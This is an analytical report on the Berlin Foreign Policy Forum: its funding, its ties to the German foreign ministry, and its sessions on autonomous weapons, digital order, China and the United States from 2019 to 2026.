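# The Berlin Foreign Policy Forum and its sessions on technology and AI

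## Who runs the forum and how a day is organised

The Berlin Foreign Policy Forum, or Berlin Forum, is a one-day conference on German and European foreign policy. The Körber-Stiftung, a nonprofit foundation in Hamburg, has organised it every year since 2011 with the Federal Foreign Office, Germany's foreign ministry. Ministers, diplomats, members of parliament, researchers and journalists spend the day on speeches, interviews and panels, and the foundation posts videos of these sessions online. Wars and alliances take up most of the agenda, and technology and AI share the rest with other foreign policy topics.

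### The foundation and its money

The entrepreneur Kurt A. Körber established the Körber-Stiftung in 1959. The foundation is the sole shareholder of Körber AG, the holding company of a technology group with more than 13,000 employees and sales of €3.1 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the foundation's *We are committed to transparency*. The company's dividends pay for the foundation's work. The chairman of Körber AG's supervisory board also sits on the foundation's Council and its Financial Board. The judicial authority of the city of Hamburg supervises the foundation.

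Apart from Körber AG, no organisation contributes more than 10% of the foundation's yearly income, so the Federal Foreign Office is not a major funder of the foundation. A partner could still pay for a good share of the forum, since a one-day conference presumably costs only a small part of that income.

Russia banned the foundation as an "undesirable" organisation in 2025. The Moscow Times' *Russia Blacklists Brigham Young University and German NGO as ‘Undesirable’* (2025) reported that the authorities made the decision on 29 April and published it on 2 June, with no explanation. Undesirable organisations may not operate in Russia. People the authorities find to be affiliated with one face up to four years in prison, and its leaders face up to six. The newspaper noted that the foundation has long been a partner of Memorial, the Russian human rights group, but it is unclear whether this was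 the reason for the ban.

The Moscow Times counted nearly 230 organisations on the list in June 2025. By July 2026, when Russia added another German foundation, the Robert Bosch Stiftung (2026) put the figure at around 380, including the broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW). DW is the Berlin Forum's partner for one of its regular interviews, so a Russian who came to speak would now be dealing with two blacklisted organisations. It is unclear whether a single panel appearance would count as affiliation, but few people who live in Russia will want to take the risk.

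### What the ministry brings, and who comes

The Körber-Stiftung launched the forum to mark the sixtieth anniversary of the German foreign ministry's re-establishment in 1951, according to the foundation's *Berlin Foreign Policy Forum*. The foundation says it has since hosted the forum "in cooperation with the Ministry", but does not mention funding.

For the third forum, the Federal Foreign Office (2013) announced more than 200 guests, invited jointly by the foundation and the ministry. The ministry's name on the invitation probably helps to attract foreign ministers. The ministry also supplies the opening speaker, who in 2013 was a minister of state, the rank below the minister. Sigmar Gabriel, Heiko Maas, Annalena Baerbock and Johann Wadephul have since opened forums as foreign minister.

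Ministry officials also speak later in the programme. The Körber-Stiftung's *Berlin Foreign Policy Forum 2021* lists Petra Sigmund, then the ministry's director general for Asia and the Pacific, as a speaker in a session on China policy. Anna Lührmann, a minister of state, joined a panel on the future of Europe, according to the foundation's *Berlin Foreign Policy Forum 2023*.

The number of guests has not changed much. According to *Flashpoints of foreign policy*, an article on the portal deutschland.de, 250 politicians and experts were expected in December 2017. The foundation says most guests come from other European countries, the United States, Asia and the Middle East. The Körber-Stiftung's list of participants for 2019 includes Ireland's finance minister, Canada's ambassador, a former deputy secretary-general of the United Nations, an editor of POLITICO Europe and a Georgetown University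 student with the title "Young Delegate". Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, a technology fellow on the ministry's policy planning staff, also attended.

A columnist for the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah called the guests "a select group" and valued the forum as a place to hear German officials' thinking at first hand (*Strategic co-op, not antagonism, must define Turkish-German relations*, 2025). The foundation says it wants to interest a wider public, especially younger people. Everyone else has to watch by video; the hosts offered a live webcast with German and English interpretation as early as 2013, and video of the 2025 forum is on YouTube. The ministry publishes its minister's speech as text, but interviews and panels mostly survive as video, which is harder to search and quote.

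### The programme of 25 November 2025

The Körber-Stiftung's *Berlin Foreign Policy Forum 2025* describes a day that ran from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. The forum had twenty speakers, not counting the moderators and the foundation's chairman, Thomas Paulsen, who welcomed the guests.

Foreign minister Johann Wadephul spoke first, in a 25-minute slot for a keynote. A keynote is comfortable for a politician because the speaker chooses the subject and the wording, nobody interrupts, and the ministry can circulate the speech as a statement of policy. Three days later, the German mission in China published an English translation, *Speech by Foreign Minister Johann Wadephul at the Berlin Foreign Policy Forum* (Wadephul, 2025), in which he reduced Germany's interests to "security, freedom and prosperity".

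The minister then stayed on stage for a half-hour interview with Anna Sauerbrey, foreign editor of the weekly *Die Zeit*. In an interview, the minister doesn't control which subjects come up, and the journalist can ask about anything he left out of his speech. Readers would need the recording, rather than the programme, to judge how hard she pressed him.

At ten, DW held a live session of Conflict Zone, its confrontational interview programme. Sarah Kelly of DW had thirty minutes to interview Ayman Safadi, Jordan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister. Guests in this format give no opening speech and have no fellow panellists to take awkward questions, which leaves them more exposed than the day's other speakers. Jens Stoltenberg, then secretary general of NATO, was the guest in 2022. He appeared online, and NATO (2022) streamed the conversation on its website. In 2023 the guest was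 Oleksii Makeiev, Ukraine's ambassador to Germany.

The first of three plenaries, or panels for all participants, began after coffee. Wang Dong of Peking University discussed global cooperation with Cristina Duarte, the UN secretary-general's special adviser on Africa, and Ingrid-Gabriela Hoven of GIZ, the German state's development agency. Three speakers sharing an hour get less than twenty minutes each, and audience questions reduce that further. Most challenges to a speaker therefore have to come from the other panelists, so the hosts' choice of panelists matters a lot. A vague answer can also go unchallenged because the moderator has to move on to the next speaker.

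Shortly before lunch, Reem Alabali Radovan, the development minister, spoke with Gordon Repinski of POLITICO for thirty minutes. She gave no keynote first, so she spent the whole session answering questions.

The plenary after lunch was about European cohesion. It brought together the head of the French foreign ministry's planning staff, the director of an Italian research institute, a Ukrainian member of parliament and Anton Hofreiter, who chairs the Bundestag's committee on the European Union.

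At three o'clock the audience split up for three parallel "coffee sessions" of an hour each. Most years the foundation has held these around lunch and called them breakout sessions or lunch sessions. The subjects in 2025 were:

- the effect of domestic politics on foreign policy, with results from The Berlin Pulse, the foundation's yearly publication built around an opinion survey
- Syria
- the link between Russia's politics at home and its conduct abroad

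A breakout session has two or three speakers instead of four, which leaves more room for detail. The listeners have chosen the subject themselves, so they are more likely to know when a speaker is bluffing. Outside partners often help run these sessions. The Carnegie Politika podcast helped with the Russia session, and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has helped with sessions on China. Because three sessions run at the same time, a topic that appears on the programme only as a breakout session reaches a fraction of the guests.

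The Körber Global Leaders Dialogue followed, a conversation between one senior guest and Nora Müller, who heads the foundation's international affairs work. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had 45 minutes. Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, was the guest in the Körber-Stiftung's *Berlin Foreign Policy Forum 2024*, and Moldova's president Maia Sandu joined by video in 2023. Judging by the format, the dialogue looks gentler than Conflict Zone because the interviewer works for the host, though the guest is alone in both. In 2023 the foundation added a "first comment", a short response from a second person, given by Johannes Schraps, a Social Democratic member of the Bundestag.

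The last plenary, on relations with the United States, featured Benedetta Berti of the NATO Parliamentary Assembly and Rebeccah Heinrichs of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Five minutes of closing remarks followed.

### No communiqué

Those closing remarks are the forum's only conclusion. The 2025 programme has no drafting session, vote or joint declaration, and the foundation describes the forum's purpose as discussion. Governments negotiate a summit communiqué and can later cite it against each other, whereas anything a minister may announce at the Berlin Forum does not bind the other participants.

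This makes any influence hard to trace. In his tenth-anniversary speech, *Opening address by Federal Minister for Foreign Affairs Heiko Maas* (Maas, 2021), the minister claimed that the forum had repeatedly given politics an impetus "from which consequences are also drawn", but he named no such consequences. He was also congratulating his own ministry's partner on an anniversary, so the remark is weak evidence.

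### Can a ministry co-host a debate about itself?

A ministry that helps invite the guests has an interest in a friendly discussion of its policy. The 2025 timetable gives this worry some support, because two German ministers were on stage for 85 of the 355 minutes of sessions for the whole audience, just under a quarter.

However, journalists from outside the foundation asked the questions for 60 of those 85 minutes. Journalists moderated every session that morning. Foundation staff moderated the sessions after lunch, except the one on Russia, but the ministers' slots were over by then.

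Opposition politicians also speak at the forum. Jürgen Hardt, foreign policy spokesman of the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), appeared in the Körber-Stiftung's *Berliner Forum Außenpolitik 2022*, and his party colleague Norbert Röttgen spoke in 2023, both when their party was in opposition. In 2024 Bijan Djir-Sarai, general secretary of the liberal FDP, had a half-hour interview with *Der Spiegel* days after his party's coalition with the Social Democrats and Greens collapsed. Hofreiter and Luise Amtsberg, who spoke in the Syria session in 2025, are both Greens and were in opposition by then.

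These politicians did not get to debate the foreign minister face to face. Hofreiter's panel started almost four hours after Wadephul's interview had ended. Hardt's task was to comment on the views of Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, about where China was heading, rather than debate Berlin's own record. When Anne-Marie Slaughter of the American think tank New America spoke in 2023, the first to comment was Michael Link, the Federal Foreign Office's coordinator for transatlantic relations, which was the subject of her talk.

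The 2024 forum came closest to a real exchange. Baerbock spent fifty minutes on a panel instead of giving a solo keynote. She appeared with Liana Fix of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and Lykke Friis, who directs a think tank in Copenhagen, and either of them could contradict her on the spot. Fix had been a programme director at the foundation in 2019, which need not have made her softer on the minister but shows how small these circles are. A year later the hosts went back to a speech followed by an interview.

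The objection seems about half right. Critics of the government speak at the forum every year, but people who would like to run the foreign ministry seldom argue there for a rival policy. Money is probably not the reason, given how the foundation finances itself. More likely, the foundation wants to keep its access to the foreign minister. The forum would lose much of its appeal without the minister, and the foundation has to ask the minister to appear again each year.

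Conflict Zone fits the same pattern. Its guests in 2022, 2023 and 2025 were NATO's secretary general, an ambassador from Ukraine and a minister from Jordan, and the 2024 programme did not include it. The toughest interview of the day has been with foreign guests, while the German foreign minister has given a speech, joined a panel or talked with a newspaper editor. A half-hour Conflict Zone interview with the minister would answer much of the objection.

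## Sessions on new weapons, digital order and AI from 2019 to 2021

### 2019: arms control and "killer robots"

The ninth Berlin Forum, on 26 November 2019, treated new technology mainly as an arms control problem. The hosts asked whether states could "develop international regimes to control new technologies in warfare" and so prevent an arms race, according to the Körber-Stiftung's *Berlin Foreign Policy Forum 2019* (2019). The session on this question, "Arms Control in the 21st Century: New Technologies, New Arms Race?", lasted an hour in the early evening, with no other session running at the same time.

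Antje Leendertse, a state secretary at Germany's Federal Foreign Office, and Alexander Grushko, a Russian deputy foreign minister, were the only two of the four panel speakers who could speak for their governments. The American speaker was Richard Burt, US chair of Global Zero, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, and the Chinese speaker was Zhao Tong of the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy in Beijing. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, moderated.

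Burt, Browne and Zhao all specialise in nuclear arms control, and the treaty that banned American and Russian intermediate-range missiles had ended that August, so a good part of the hour probably went to missiles rather than AI. Some guests on the Körber-Stiftung's list of participants knew the newer subjects well, including Christopher Painter of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace and Sibylle Bauer, who directed armament and disarmament studies at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

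The ministry had already given its view that morning of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision on each strike. Maas (2019), in *Speech by Foreign Minister Heiko Maas*, used the campaigners' term "killer robots" and announced "a real breakthrough". A few days earlier, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, had agreed for the first time on eleven principles for regulating autonomous weapons. Maas credited the Alliance for Multilateralism, a group of more than 60 countries that Germany had launched with France, Canada and others.

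The word "breakthrough" overstated the result, since the principles are not binding. The CCW also works by consensus, so the text had to be mild enough for governments that did not want any treaty to accept, and the Alliance could not have secured their votes.

Maas also called for independent access to Xinjiang, where reports suggested that China was holding hundreds of thousands of Uighurs in camps. He named relations with China as a project for Germany's EU presidency in 2020, but did not talk about the country's technology.

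### From eleven principles to the Geneva decision of 2026

Seven years later, governments had not started to negotiate a treaty. In October 2026 the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a mandate for negotiations, with fifteen days of talks a year in 2027 and 2028, ending in a draft protocol. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries wanted a faster schedule, with twenty-five days of talks and a draft in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, and Løvold saw the vote as a sign of broad support for controls.

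The CCW conference in Geneva ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November 2026, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. Most states wanted a mandate for a legally binding treaty, but all 128 parties had to agree. They settled for asking governments "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

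Bot Mutiny called this a collapse. Ziegler (2026), who teaches international law in Lausanne, described it more mildly in his title, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Both descriptions are fair, because the attempt to get a treaty mandate failed but governments agreed to start drafting rules.

The drafting will run into the same difficulty, because Russia can object to a finished text just as it objected to the mandate. The Guardian noted that the CCW has produced no new law on weapons for 30 years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty within a year, but Germany was not among them. Germany did not necessarily oppose them, but its role was quieter than Maas's speech would have led his audience to expect.

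### 2020: Eric Schmidt on "A New Global Digital Order?"

Because of the pandemic, guests could attend the 2020 forum only online. *German foreign policy in an era of transformation*, a sponsored article by Fix, who ran the forum, reports more than 70,000 live views that year.

The last item on 24 November was "A New Global Digital Order?", a special session with Aspen Institute Germany. According to the Körber-Stiftung's *Berlin Foreign Policy Forum 2020* (2020), the only guest was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who joined by video from Washington for an hour. Rüdiger Lentz of the Aspen Institute and Elisabeth von Hammerstein of the Körber-Stiftung interviewed him.

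Aspen Germany (2020) put a recording on its YouTube channel. Its written summary covers the topics but not Schmidt's answers. The moderators asked what the pandemic meant for security, how technology was changing relations between Europe, the United States and China, and what to expect from Joe Biden, who had just won the US presidential election. They also discussed Europe's "digital sovereignty", the aim of relying less on foreign digital technology suppliers. Schmidt explained his views at length that autumn in testimony to Congress and in official reports, and he presumably said much the same in Berlin.

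#### The commission and its argument

The forum's programme listed Schmidt as chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress had created the commission in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 to work out how the United States should develop AI for national security. Its fifteen members included the heads of Oracle and Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

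The commission could only advise, but its staff wrote its recommendations as ready-made legislation. According to *How Google's former CEO Eric Schmidt helped write A.I. laws in Washington* (Javers, 2022), Congress adopted some sections word for word.

Schmidt testified to a House subcommittee two months before the Berlin session, and the transcript is in the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021). He started from the premise that AI differs from an ordinary weapon, such as a smarter missile, because it speeds up work in every field of science. He expected a country that leads in AI to pull ahead in biology, medicine and many other fields.

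He then argued that China was "no longer a near peer" but a peer, because a gap of a year or two was small enough to be a serious problem. This claim was looser than it sounds, since Schmidt conceded in the same passage that China did not lead in most areas of AI, with TikTok's recommendation algorithm as a possible exception. If China took the lead, he expected it to use AI against American interests, and he said authoritarian governments were already using the technology to consolidate power. He concluded, "We want America to win."

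The NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), published a month before the forum, made the case for working with allies. It proposed a Digital Coalition of democratic states and private companies, starting with a summit, and a dialogue on emerging technologies between the United States and the European Union, led by cabinet members and supported by working groups. It also recommended that the United States provide expertise to help NATO adopt AI and have more American officials take part in setting international technical standards.

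In their final report, the commissioners explained why the United States could not do this alone. They approved the report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). NSCAI's chapter *A Favorable International Technology Order* argued that a country that builds its digital networks with Chinese equipment gives Beijing influence over it. Democracies therefore had to offer alternatives at a competitive price and align their export controls and their screening of foreign investment. Export controls need to be aligned because an American ban on selling a machine to China achieves little if a Dutch or Japanese company sells the same machine.

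The commission's division of the world into democracies and authoritarian rivals was not entirely consistent, since its October report also recommended a formal agreement on AI for defence with Vietnam, a one-party state. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, objected more fundamentally that AI does not become democratic merely because Americans build it, and that Washington had spent its money on deploying untested systems instead of enforcing civil rights law.

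The harder question for a European audience was what kind of partnership this would be. In a March 2021 POLITICO interview, reposted on a defence forum by xizhimen (2021) as *Ex-Google chief*, Schmidt said Europe was "simply not big enough on the platform side" to compete with China and would need to work with the United States. He may well have been right about Europe's size, but many Europeans who talk about digital sovereignty want to depend less on American platforms as well as Chinese ones, and his proposal would do little to help them do that.

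#### Schmidt's investments

Javers, a reporter for the American broadcaster CNBC, counted more than 50 AI investments by Schmidt, or by firms and funds tied to him, during his time as the commission's chair. One of the first was a stake in Beacon, a logistics start-up, five months after his appointment. Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, told CNBC this was "absolutely a conflict of interest", although "technically legal".

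Schmidt's spokesperson replied that Schmidt had followed all the rules. People close to him said he had disclosed the investments to the government in a confidential filing, and Javers found no sign that he had broken any law or ethics rule. Congress had also wanted people from industry on the commission, so some overlap was intended.

The reply largely fails to address Shaub's complaint, which was about what the public could not see. Senator Elizabeth Warren took up the matter in December 2022 in her office's *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO’s Conflicts of Interest* (2022). She put the AI investments of Schmidt and his business partners at more than $2 billion and asked the defence secretary how the department policed its advisers.

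Most of this came out after the Berlin session, but the outline was already public. That September, Fortune (2020) had mentioned Schmidt's AI start-ups and his large holding in Alphabet, Google's parent company. The forum's programme described him as the commission's chair, a former head of Google and co-founder of Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic venture, but didn't mention his current investments. Aspen's list of questions doesn't include one about them either, though the list is incomplete.

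Schmidt may be right about China despite his conflict of interest. In 2019, his foundation put $17 million into an investment fund with links to China, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. That investment suggests that profiting from fear of the country was not his only aim.

The conflict of interest matters more for some of his advice than for the rest. An AI investor gains when the government spends more on AI, and the commission recommended $40 billion. A large Alphabet shareholder gains if Europe gives up on building its own platforms. Tighter export controls, however, would shrink the market for American technology. The advice to Europe was therefore some of the advice that most needed a sceptical second speaker, and the format did not include one.

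### "A Great Decoupling?"

Earlier that afternoon, a panel had discussed whether the United States, Europe and China were heading for decoupling, the deliberate reduction of trade, investment and technology ties. Its title was "The US-Europe-China Triangle: A Great Decoupling?". The speakers were:

- Keyu Jin, an economist at the London School of Economics
- Kishore Mahbubani of the National University of Singapore
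- Stormy-Annika Mildner, head of external economic policy at the BDI, the federation of German industries
- Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist who coined the term "soft power"

Nobody on the panel held government office or worked for a technology company. Judging by their other work, not the session itself, few were likely to defend a complete break with China. Mahbubani had published a book that year criticising Washington for entering a contest with China without a long-term strategy. Nye had long argued that the two countries would have to both compete and cooperate. The BDI had called China a "systemic competitor" in 2019, but its members had large sales there to protect.

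Schmidt was closer to this position than his language about winning suggests. He told the House subcommittee that American research would suffer if the country shut out Chinese graduate students, who had helped write many of the best papers. If they stayed in China, he said, they would found companies there that would trouble Congress a decade later. He also said that after the US government began to fight over TikTok's American operations, China banned the export of the app's algorithm, and American researchers lost the chance to study it.

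His commission took the same position in its final report, writing that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce", a passage Klein quoted in the South China Morning Post. Schmidt called the rivalry a "stable tension" at another event in 2020, GZERO Media reported.

Hardly anyone in this debate wanted to cut every tie with China or sell it everything, so the dispute was over what to restrict. A German exporter of machine tools and an American defence official would give very different answers. The panel had someone to speak for the exporter, but nobody in charge of export controls.

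### 2021: Estonia, China and the United States on digital power

One of the main questions at the forum on 23 November 2021 was how Europe should position itself in the "intensifying tech competition" between the United States and China, according to the Körber-Stiftung. The plenary on this subject was "The Geopolitics of the Digital Transformation". Mildner, who had moved from the BDI to the Aspen Institute, moderated it.

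Fix had announced four speakers, including Spain's economy minister, Nadia Calviño, but she is not in the final programme. That left Estonia's foreign minister, Eva-Maria Liimets, as the only European on a panel about how ready Europe was for the digital age. The other speakers were Yan Xuetong, who headed an institute of international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Nadia Schadlow of the Hudson Institute, a former deputy national security adviser under President Trump. Only Liimets was in office, so Yan and Schadlow, though they had some influence at home, could not commit their governments to anything.

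The three brought very different views to the discussion, judging by their countries' experience and their earlier work rather than by what they said in Berlin. Estonians vote, pay their taxes and sign contracts online. In 2007, during a dispute with Russia over a Soviet war memorial, cyberattacks hit the country's banks, newspapers and ministries. An Estonian minister therefore tends to see digital technology as a matter of national defence, for which Estonia relies on NATO and above all on the United States.

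Yan is a realist, meaning he explains world politics mainly by the power of states. He had argued that the world was becoming bipolar, with China and the United States far ahead of all other countries, and that the two would compete over digital technology more than over ideology. On this view, other countries have no reason to join a bloc and can side with Washington on one issue and Beijing on another.

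Schadlow was the main author of the Trump administration's 2017 National Security Strategy, which described China as a rival that wanted to weaken American security and prosperity. She had criticised earlier governments for believing that trade would make China more liberal. If she is right, a European country that buys Chinese networks because they are cheap creates a risk for its allies as well as itself.

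Yan and Schadlow both saw a long contest between two great powers in which technology was central, but they differed on whether Europe could stay out of it. Estonia could not easily follow Yan's advice because it needed American protection from Russia. Germany sold far more to China and had more reason to be tempted. Calviño, from a large euro-area economy, would have been useful on this question.

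A short follow-up dealt with computer games and international relations. The breakout session "Transatlantic China Policy: Perspectives from Berlin and Washington" featured Petra Sigmund, the ministry's Asia director, and Lisa Curtis of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Curtis had worked on South and Central Asia at the US National Security Council. The session overlapped with the other technology session of the day.

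### The Geneva Conventions in the digital age

In the competing breakout session, Peter Maurer, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), discussed "The Geneva Conventions in the Digital Age" with Marietje Schaake of Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center.

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect people who are not fighting, such as civilians, prisoners and the wounded. An additional protocol of 1977 allows armies to attack only military targets and defines attacks as "acts of violence". This definition works well enough for bombs and shells, but it is much less clear how it applies to a computer operation that shuts down a power company's network or deletes a city's medical records, because such an operation causes no physical damage.

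It is illegal for an army to disable a civilian power company's network during a war if doing so counts as an attack. If only physical damage counts as an attack, the rule against attacking civilian objects may not apply, although people lose their electricity either way. The ICRC's published position is that an operation designed to disable a computer is an attack, whatever the method. Some governments and lawyers define "attack" more narrowly.

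Lawyers also disagree about whether data counts as one of the civilian "objects" that the protocol protects. If it does not, an army could perhaps delete a country's social security records without breaking this rule, although burning the same records on paper would clearly break it. The ICRC considers this result hard to reconcile with the purpose of the law, and that view seems right.

Most cyberattacks also happen outside armed conflict, where the Conventions generally don't apply. A better definition of "attack" would not help a hospital that criminals shut down in peacetime. This peacetime gap was closer to Schaake's work as president of the CyberPeace Institute, which helps civilian victims of cyberattacks.

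### The same subject in private

Eight months before the 2021 forum, the foundation had discussed nearly the same subject behind closed doors at its 175th Bergedorf Round Table. The Round Table has brought together politicians and experts in "small and intimate groups" since 1961, according to the Körber-Stiftung's *Bergedorf Round Table*, and its discussions are confidential, according to the Körber-Stiftung's *Our Political Breakfasts and Background Discussions 2025* (2025). The Körber-Stiftung's *The Geopolitics of Digital Transformation* (2021) describes an online meeting of 30 people on 26 and 27 March 2021, who discussed Europe's digital sovereignty and who should regulate new technologies. The Körber-Stiftung's participant list includes more officials than the November panel did: Estonia's president Kersti Kaljulaid, a vice-minister from the Chinese Communist Party's international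 department and the French secretary of state for digital affairs. A Microsoft lobbyist and Schaake also took part. The public panel had a Chinese professor rather than a party official, which suggests that confidentiality attracts people who would not debate in front of cameras. However, outsiders learn little about what participants said. A short notice from RIAC (2021), the Russian think tank whose director took part, mentions "the threat of a digital schism" but attributes no view to anyone. Participants may still talk about their own opinions, as Nanjira Sambuli of the Digital Impact Alliance did on the podcast episode Improving Society's *Nanjira Sambuli on »The Geopolitics of Digital Transformation«*. The foundation held another private meeting on the subject in Berlin in July 2026, about AI and the influence of middle powers, according to the Körber-Stiftung's *Hacking the System?*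 (2026).

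## China, the United States and technology on the programme from 2022 to 2026

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Berlin Forum stopped holding main-stage sessions on technology. From 2022 to 2025, no session title mentioned AI or digital technology, although OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety a year later. The session closest to these topics was a 2023 breakout session on the militarization of space.

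The forum held a plenary session on relations with the United States every year. It held one on China in 2022 but only breakout sessions on China after that, and no session title mentioned China in 2025.

| Year | China | United States | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "Where is China headed?" (plenary); "China and Russia – United Against the West?" (breakout) | "Times of Change? The Future of Transatlantic Relations" | None |
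| 2023 | "United by Values, Divided on China?" (breakout) | "Put to the Test: Transatlantic Relations in a Contested World Order" | "The Militarization of Space" (breakout) |
| 2024 | "Managing expectations: China's approach towards wars and crises" (breakout) | "After the Ballot: What's Next for the Transatlantic Partnership?" | None |
| 2025 | None | "Volatile America, Vulnerable Europe?" | None |

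A panel on China can easily turn to chips or rare earths, so its title alone is not enough to tell whether technology came up. The speakers and the news at the time are better evidence, though not proof.

### 2022: the war and the chip controls

The hosts of the 2022 forum asked how Germany and Europe should deal with the "geo-economic distortions" of the war, according to the Körber-Stiftung's *Berlin Foreign Policy Forum 2022*. This mostly meant energy. Germany had bought more than half of its imported gas from Russia, and many politicians now asked whether it was making the same mistake with China.

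On 7 October 2022, less than two weeks before the forum, the US government restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. This was probably the most important step in technology competition that year, but no session was about it.

A week before the forum, the White House had published a security strategy that named China as the only rival with both the will and, increasingly, the technological power to reshape the international order. Thomas Wright, senior director for strategic planning at the US National Security Council, was the speaker best placed to explain it. He discussed national security strategies with Michael Scharfschwerdt, the German foreign ministry's head of policy planning, in a breakout session that ran at the same time as three others. The hour-long session also included a presentation of opinion polls.

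Franziska Brantner, a parliamentary state secretary at the economy ministry, spoke in a plenary session about peace and conflict in the Indo-Pacific. Her ministry vets foreign takeovers, and three weeks later the German cabinet blocked the sale of a chip factory in Dortmund to a Chinese-owned company.

Kevin Rudd had a 45-minute session on China's direction while the Communist Party was holding the congress that gave Xi Jinping a third term as leader. In *The Avoidable War*, published that year, Rudd had argued that Washington and Beijing should agree on red lines to prevent a war and then compete openly within them. He expected them to keep competing in technology, among other areas. On this view, chip controls are a normal part of the rivalry, as long as neither side mistakes them for preparations for war.

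In the breakout session on China and Russia, Zhao Long of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies spoke with Alexander Gabuev of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Western sanctions had cut Russia off from many chips and machine tools, so an obvious question for the two was whether Chinese companies would supply these instead. The transatlantic session had a single guest, Julianne Smith, the US ambassador to NATO, who was a natural choice in a year of war but whose job did not include export controls.

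### 2023: dependence on China, and war in space

By 2023 European governments had mostly switched from talking about decoupling to "de-risking", which means keeping most trade with China while relying on it less for critical goods. The German government adopted this aim in its first China strategy that July.

The session "United by Values, Divided on China?" was the most likely place for a discussion of de-risking. One speaker, Alicia García-Herrero of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, is an economist who has written a lot about Europe's trade with China. The other two, Jonathan Lehrer of the foundation and Jacob Poushter of the Pew Research Center, were there to present survey results. The three shared 45 minutes, so it seems unlikely that they got far into the difficult part of de-risking, deciding which goods count as critical.

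According to the Körber-Stiftung, the session on the militarization of space took place at the same time, so guests had to choose between China and technology, as they had in 2021. Andrea Rotter, who heads foreign and security policy at an academy of the Hanns Seidel Foundation in Munich, gave the talk. Niklas Nienaß, a Green member of the European Parliament's industry committee, made the first comment.

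The war in Ukraine had made space a more urgent subject. About an hour before the invasion, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems that Ukraine's army and many civilians used. The attack also cut the remote link to some 5,800 wind turbines run from Germany. Ukraine then came to rely on Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX. Europe had nothing comparable, so a discussion of space was likely to include dependence on an American supplier.

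### 2024 and 2025: a specialist in AI governance talks about wars

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing spoke at lunch in 2024 about how China deals with wars and crises. The Körber-Stiftung introduced her as deputy director of the university's Center for International Security and Strategy. The programme did not mention that she also helps to run Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI.

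This looks like a missed opportunity. American and Chinese officials had held their first government talks on AI in Geneva that May, and few people could have told a Berlin audience more about Beijing's aims in those talks. She may have raised AI anyway, since military AI fits a session on crises. But guests interested in AI had no reason to choose her session over the ones on democracy and the Middle East.

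The plenary on the United States took place a week after Donald Trump's second election victory. Amanda Sloat, a former official in Joe Biden's National Security Council, spoke with Ken Weinstein of the Hudson Institute and Nils Schmid, foreign affairs spokesman of the Social Democrats. Trade was a hard subject to avoid, because Trump had promised tariffs on nearly all imports and Germany sells more to the United States than to almost any other country.

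In 2025 the equivalent session featured Benedetta Berti and Rebeccah Heinrichs, who both work mainly on defence. Wang Dong, the only Chinese speaker that year, was on the panel about global cooperation. Over the four years the sessions on the United States included an ambassador to NATO and several security experts, but nobody from a technology company or in charge of trade policy.

### The Berlin Pulse

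The forum's most precise evidence on China and the United States comes from the survey in the Körber-Stiftung's *The Berlin Pulse*, which appears alongside essays by international authors. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans parallel questions since 2017. According to *Americans Increasingly See Strains in U.S.-Germany Ties as Germans Remain Pessimistic* (Poushter and Lippert, 2026), the two organisations write these questions together and each polls its own country.

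The polling company forsa telephoned a random sample of 1,503 people in Germany between 15 and 26 September 2025 for the Körber-Stiftung's *The Berlin Pulse 2025/2026* (2025). The margin of error was 2.5 percentage points. Ipsos surveyed 1,015 Americans online for Pew in the same month, with a margin of error of 3.1 points.

Because the German and American surveys used different methods, a gap of a few points between the two countries means little. When asked how committed Trump was to peace in Ukraine, 17% of Americans chose "not sure", while only 1% of Germans said they did not know. The American questionnaire offered that answer, and people may also find it easier to click on than to say to an interviewer.

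#### Germans on the United States

Changes within one country are more reliable if the question's wording stays the same. The pollsters have asked Germans every year how they rate current relations between Germany and the United States. In 2024, 74% called them good. A year later, according to the Körber-Stiftung's *Transatlantische Beziehungen* (2025), 27% called them good and 73% bad. In 2026, 21% called them good and 77% bad.

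Americans were slower to call relations bad. Only 24% did so in 2025. That share grew in 2026, and Lippert reports that Democrats are now much more negative than Republicans.

The pollsters also asked Germans whether they saw the United States as a partner on particular issues. The share who did fell from 64% in 2024 to 21% in 2025 on promoting free trade, and from 49% to 31% on dealing with China. American opinion of Germany hardly changed, with 52% seeing it as a partner on China, down from 55%.

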